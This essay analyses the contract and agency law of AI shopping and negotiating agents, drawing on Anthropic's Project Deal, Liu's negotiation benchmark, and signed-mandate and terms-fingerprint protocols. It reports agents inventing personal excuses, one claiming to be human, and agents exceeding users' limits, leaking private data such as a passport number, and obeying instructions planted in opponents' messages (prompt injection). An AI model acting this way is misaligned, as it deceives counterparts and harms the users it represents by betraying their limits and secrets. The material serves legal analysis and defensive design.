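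|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, by chance | Yes | No |
| C | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, by chance | No | No |
| D | Opus 4.5 | No | No |

Volunteers did not learn until the end which market was real or that Anthropic was comparing models. In market A, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items. The deals were worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. The volunteers then met and exchanged the goods.

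### Stronger and weaker models

Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and Haiku 4.5 was its smallest. In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku.

Opus agents also got better prices than Haiku agents. The same broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. Across the 161 items that sold at least twice, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. When Opus sold to Haiku, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents, though the two groups of sales may have involved different items. The $38 bicycle sale was not carried out, because the real market ran entirely on Opus.

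The volunteers did not seem to notice the difference, even though the survey showed them the results of all four markets. They rated the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could be due to chance.

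Instructions to bargain hard made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews.

The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, would see each other at work the next day, and were spending the company's money. The sums were small and nobody was trying to cheat. Anthropic also sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in finding that the stronger one gets better deals. The price gaps are probably real, since Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets, but the same gaps might not appear in a market for used cars.

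### What the volunteers agreed to, and when

The volunteers joined the experiment, answered the interview questions, and later turned up to swap the goods. Only the swap involved a decision about a particular item at a particular price.

The agents' closing messages in Slack could hardly bind anyone on their own. People could watch two markets and knew that Anthropic had not yet announced which was real, so any sale they saw was at most conditional on that announcement. Contract law allows conditional sales, and as in *Quoine*, the lack of human review was no obstacle to a binding sale.

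It is harder to say whether a short interview can authorize a particular purchase. One volunteer's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. A legal agent's actual authority extends to details the principal left open. In Riedl and Desai's example, someone told to send a document by overnight mail may choose the courier if none is specified. A colleague sent out with $100 to shop for a friend who he knew liked snowboarding could reasonably have bought that snowboard, but not if the friend had mentioned already owning the same one.

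An agent that knows little about its user may therefore have wide authority, because the user left so much open. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a September sequel, shows more clearly how little an agent knows. Employees in six offices traded books through Claude agents. Each person had a five-minute chat with Claude and separately ranked ten books. The agent's ranking matched its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, which is fair, but few people would give a human buyer with that record wide authority. The company concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about people, not because they traded badly.

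Whether an interview authorizes a purchase should depend partly on the stakes. Under the Restatement's official comments, serious consequences for the principal can cast doubt on whether the principal authorized an act, even when the instructions leave room for discretion. On that reasoning, an interview might authorize a $20 purchase but not a $9,000 one that fits the same description. Shopping agents already make purchases between those amounts. Riedl and Desai mention an agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees.

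If any agent lacked authority to make a deal, the exchange of goods probably cured the problem. The volunteers knew by then what their agents had agreed to, so anyone who took an item home ratified the purchase. The snowboard's buyer was photographed with it. A shopper whose parcel arrives before she has read her agent's report is in a weaker position, because the seller has already performed its side of the deal.

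In one purchase, the agent's authority was unusually clear. A volunteer called Mikaela told her agent to buy itself a present, and it paid $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. Mikaela was the legal buyer, since an AI agent can't own anything.

### A bad bargain or a defective one

No one made a false statement to the person represented by Haiku or pressured them, so their remaining argument is unconscionability, the doctrine against grossly one-sided contracts. The Restatement does not treat a bargain as unconscionable merely because one side had less bargaining power, and the American cases that undo a sale over its price involve much larger gaps. In *Jones v. Star Credit* (1969), a couple on welfare had agreed to pay $900, plus charges, for a freezer worth at most $300. A New York trial court let them stop at the roughly $620 they had already paid. A difference of $27 on a ten-year-old bicycle that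 needs repairs is much smaller, and $38 may have been closer to its real value.

The doctrine of mistake does not let the seller out of the contract either. If she wrongly assumes that her agent bargains as well as everyone else's, her mistake is about the agent, not the bicycle, and the buyer has no reason to know of it. The contract stands, as it always has for people who hire a poor negotiator, and any complaint is against the negotiator or whoever supplied it.

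That complaint could be serious if the supplier chose the weaker model for its own reasons. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, and a human agent who acts for both sides must tell both.

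Anthropic supplied the agents on both sides of every sale. The volunteers knew that, but they didn't know that some of them had a weaker model in markets B and C. No goods changed hands in those markets, so nobody lost anything because of the secrecy. If a commercial marketplace gave buyers the weaker model because sellers paid its fees, it would be doing something the law forbids a human broker to do. If the seller knew about it, the buyer might also be able to cancel the sale, since a principal can usually get out of a deal that her agent made while secretly serving the other side.

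### Other tests of negotiating agents

Microsoft researchers built a larger simulation, Magentic Marketplace (2025), in which customers' AI agents searched for businesses, compared offers and paid. All the models tested strongly favored the first offer they received. Responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. A customer whose agent takes the first acceptable offer has a valid contract but may never learn that a better offer was coming.

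*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured something closer to agency law. In its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a model negotiates for a simulated user against an opponent that follows a fixed script. Tasks include seeking a refund, disputing a hospital bill and selling something. The model receives the worst terms the user will accept, the range of offers it may accept alone, and private facts it should not reveal. It must ask the user about any offer between those two limits. In 30% of the situations, the user sets a stricter limit halfway through.

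Liu ran 17 freely downloadable models through 1,435 scenarios each. He counted a negotiation as a success only if the model got the right outcome without exceeding its authority, agreeing to terms below the limit or revealing a secret. The best model succeeded 75% of the time and the worst 6%. A simple program that followed careful rules succeeded 92% of the time. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach.

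The breaches differ in what they do to the contract with the other side.

| What the AI agent did | How often, depending on the model | Likely effect on the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to terms below the user's limit | 1% to 26% of negotiations | Binding if the other side reasonably believed the agent had authority |
| Agreed, or shared a protected document, without the approval it needed | 2% to 23% | The same for the agreement; the document is out either way |
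| Revealed the user's limit | 2% to 80% | None; the user has a valid contract on poor terms |
| Obeyed an instruction planted in the other side's message | 5% to 57% of negotiations that contained one | The person who planted it should not be able to enforce the deal |

When Liu made his careful program state its limit in one added sentence, every deal landed exactly on that limit and the user gained nothing. This is a worst case, because the scripted opponent exploits a revealed limit more fully than current AI negotiators tend to. Some of Anthropic's agents also revealed their limits. Rowan's agent told the whole market it had "up to $100" for a bicycle, and Mikaela's told the seller it could spend anything under $5, but nobody took advantage of either.

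Liu did not test the strongest commercial models, and he ran most of those he did test with step-by-step reasoning switched off. His failure rates are therefore a poor guide to what a customer of a leading company would experience now. They are better evidence that an agent can sign a deal without having done its job.

### When one AI agent lies to another

In Project Deal, one volunteer's agent offered a day with her dog, and another volunteer's agent arranged to take it. During the negotiation, one of the agents apologized for a slow reply and made up an excuse about being busy moving to a new home, including a story about a chair. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a similar earlier case, in which an AI agent running a small shop in the office claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

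The claim about the chair was harmless because a borrower's furniture doesn't affect whether someone lends them a dog. Suppose instead that the bicycle shop's AI agent tells a customer's AI agent that a bicycle's old brakes are new, and the customer's agent pays $320. No human made or heard the false claim. The shop might argue that the customer cannot cancel, because she was asleep and did not rely on the claim, and her agent is a program that cannot believe anything.

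Older English law gives that argument some support. In a 1903 case, a judge defined deceiving as inducing "a man" to believe something false. In *Renault v Fleetpro* (2007), a car broker made a similar argument after obtaining discounts that Renault reserved for members of an airline pilots' association. The orders had gone into Renault's computer system without an employee checking them. The High Court in London saw no reason in principle why a fraudulent misrepresentation could not be made to a machine, if its owner had set it up to treat true and false information differently. Courts outside England may follow the decision but don't have to. Its reasoning suits AI agents well, because the customer relied on the statement by leaving the decision to software that would take it into account.

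The false statement only needs to have entered the process the customer chose for making the decision and affected the result. The agent does not need to "rely" on it in any psychological sense. This rule treats the customer the same whether her agent is a tool or something like a legal agent, since a lie told to a human agent also counts as a lie told to the principal.

The effect of a lie is also easier to measure on an AI agent than on a human buyer, who can't hear the same pitch afresh without the claim about the brakes. An expert witness can run the agent through the same conversation a hundred times with the false sentence and a hundred times without it. If the agent buys in 80 runs with the sentence and 35 without it (invented figures), the sentence evidently mattered. Liu ran a similar test on the sentence that revealed the limit. The method requires the same model, the same instructions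 and the full conversation, but providers regularly retire old models.

Reliance also has to be justified. A court would presumably ask whether a reasonable person could have let a program act on that kind of statement. A seller's description of its own goods easily passes that test, but a seller's claim to know what the buyer's user really wants does not.

Because cancellation does not require scienter, two programs can produce a voidable sale without anyone on either side having done anything dishonest.

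### Instructions hidden in a message

An AI agent reads all the text in a message, including text its user will never look at. Someone can plant instructions in a message that tell the agent to accept an offer or hand over private information, which security researchers call prompt injection. It raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points compared with a cooperative opponent, the largest increase among the conversational tactics in Liu's benchmark. Some models sent the user's passport number to an opponent that had no need for it.

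Planted text disguised as a message from the user, the platform or a regulator is an ordinary lie about who is speaking. Courts should have little trouble calling it fraud, because the writer knew it was false and wanted the agent to act on it. Scienter is easy to prove here because the text itself is good evidence of the intent.

Other planted text exploits the way the model works without making any claim. The nearest American authority is *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), in which the SEC accused a trader of hacking into a server to see a company's results before their release and making about $286,000 overnight. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, thought that using a false identity to get into a computer was plainly deceptive, but was less sure about exploiting a weakness in the code, which might be "mere theft". That was a securities case, but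 the same distinction could apply to the two kinds of injection.

Whether a machine can be fooled mostly no longer matters in criminal law. England's Fraud Act 2006 covers false representations submitted to a system that responds without human intervention. The US Supreme Court held in *Neder v. United States* (1999) that federal fraud statutes do not require proof that the victim relied on the lie, only that the lie was material.

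The label matters less in contract law, because the hijacker loses on several grounds. He knows that the agent's "yes" is not the user's, so he cannot hold her to its apparent meaning under the objective test or claim he reasonably believed the agent had authority. A court might even find no contract at all, as when someone seizes a person's hand and forces a signature. The user's difficulty will be finding the instruction, since she has to keep the original messages and know where to look. If an outsider planted the instruction and the seller was innocent, the seller may be protected as it would be against any third party's fraud.

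Talking an agent into a silly deal is different from hijacking it. Anthropic's employees goaded the agent in the blue blazer into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal journalists talked another shop-running agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. A customer who gets a discount by arguing well has done nothing wrong, and the shop chose to sell through an agent. But nobody could reasonably think that a shop had authorized its agent to give everything away, so the journalists would have had a weak claim to the PlayStation if the shop had refused to hand it over.

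### Signed mandates

Many of these disputes would be simpler if a seller could check what an AI agent's user had authorized. FBT Gibbons' *The Identity Problem* starts with a more basic question, which is who the seller is dealing with. A logged-in account, a familiar device and a payment card identify the customer well enough in ordinary online shopping, but poorly when software is using all three.

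Google's proposal is the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, which it announced on September 16, 2025, and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords. The protocol relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an AI agent may buy and pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers purchases with the user present and purchases without her. For the bicycle customer who is asleep, it would work roughly like this:

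1. She tells her AI agent what she wants. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment, with limits such as a road bicycle for at most $350. The drafts also identify the cryptographic key that the agent will use to sign.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no AI model involved, shows her the limits, and she signs.
3. The agent finds a bicycle and agrees on $320. The shop sends it a signed checkout file stating the item and the price.
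4. The agent fills in "closed" mandates for this sale and signs them. They contain a hash of the checkout file, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anybody alters it.
5. The shop's ordinary code checks that the file is the one it sent and that the sale respects her limits. The company that holds her payment details checks the payment mandate before it releases them.
6. The shop and the payment processor return signed receipts.

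If she is present, she signs the final checkout herself and the agent needs no discretion.

A signed mandate largely solves the problem of an agent that exceeds a customer's private limit, on which the two theories of attribution disagree, because the shop's software rejects the sale before anyone loses anything. In Robb's case, a mandate listing a minimum price would have blocked the lower offer, though AP2 covers shops and payments, not private sellers' messages or home visits.

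AP2 has some weak points. The seller can see any limit it can check, which Liu's results suggest puts the buyer at a disadvantage. But the protocol tells agents to reveal only the limits relevant to a sale, and only when they present the closed mandate, by which time the price should be settled. A shop would also find it harder to exploit a price cap in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies, than one in the purchase mandate. AP2 forbids using an open mandate for a second purchase unless the first was rejected, but this rule is addressed to the agent, which the specification elsewhere treats as a potential attacker.

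The most important weakness for consent is that the specification lets a seller accept the signature of an agent provider on a list it trusts instead of the user's own credential. The seller then relies on the provider's claim that the user approved. That may be enough for the seller, but it is not enough when the user's dispute is with the provider, as Robb's was with Meta.

### The Legal Context Protocol

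A mandate records what the agent may buy but leaves out the seller's terms. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, published on June 24, 2026, describes a standard for recording those terms. The association, a private American body that runs arbitrations, maintains the standard with the company Integra Ledger, and contributors include Google and IBM. Before an AI agent commits to a deal, it downloads the terms and checks that their fingerprint, another hash, matches the one the seller quoted. The payment then carries the fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either side can recompute the fingerprint from its copy and prove which version applied.

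If each sale had carried a fingerprint of its terms, Air Canada could have proved the tariff terms it never produced, and it would have been obvious that Quoine's risk statement was not among the agreed terms.

At the minimum level, Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* only requires a business to put a small file at a fixed address on its website with a link to a downloadable terms document. The fingerprint is optional, and so is requiring the other side to accept. A business could follow the standard and still replace the document next month, leaving an agent's user with no proof of the old version unless the agent had saved it. At the fullest level, the files can require a signature before any transaction and identify the exact arbitration clause.

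That last feature deserves some suspicion, because an arbitration clause takes away the right to go to court and the association earns its income from arbitration. If a customer's AI agent signs the clause at 3 a.m., the fingerprint proves the clause's wording but leaves open whether she agreed to it. The association acknowledges in its announcement that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable" and only makes the agreement provable.

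### What a signature can repair

Together, the two protocols would help most with authority and with disputes about terms.

| Problem | Signed mandate | Fingerprinted terms |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeded its user's limits | Mostly cured, because the seller's software rejects the sale | No help |
| The sides disagree about which terms applied | Little help | Cured, if the seller uses the fingerprint |
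| The seller's agent made a false statement | Helps only if the statement is in the signed checkout file | No help, and may prove a disclaimer |
| Someone hijacked the buyer's agent | Confines the harm to purchases within her limits | No help |
| The price was a mistake | Proves the price, but not that the seller meant it | Helps only if the terms cover errors |
| The seller wore the user down before she signed | No help; her signature is what the seller wanted | No help |
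| The agent misunderstood what she wanted | No help if the misunderstanding is in the mandate | No help |

The third row could change with little effort. AP2 leaves the contents of the checkout file largely to the seller and the shopping system. If the bicycle shop had to list "new front and rear brakes" in the file it signs, the customer would have a false statement signed by the shop. At present, neither record covers the haggling, where most of the false statements would occur.

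The last two rows show how a signature can also hurt the person who gives it. The user's agent works out what she wants and then writes the mandate, but the AP2 specification doesn't cover the first step. If the snowboard buyer had signed a mandate for a snowboard under $100, the seller would have had excellent proof of consent to a purchase that made no sense. Robb's "Allow Always" gave Meta the same kind of proof with much less cryptography. A court that receives a signed mandate should therefore still ask what the screen displayed and whether an ordinary user would have understood it.

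*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) goes further and proposes a design intended to make a breach impossible instead of provable. An AI agent works inside a sealed program and must attach to each action a mathematical proof that it complies with the contract. The program runs the action only if the proof is valid. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent with a budget of €2,000 and an instruction to send the passport only to the consulate. When a planted message tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere, the program blocks the action without having to recognize the trick.

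This protects against hijacking and divided loyalties better than a mandate because it restricts every action, not just the payment. It also takes more work, since somebody has to write the family's wishes in a language a machine can check. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcement "cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing". If the contract had allowed any snowboard under $100, the agent could have proved that the duplicate complied.
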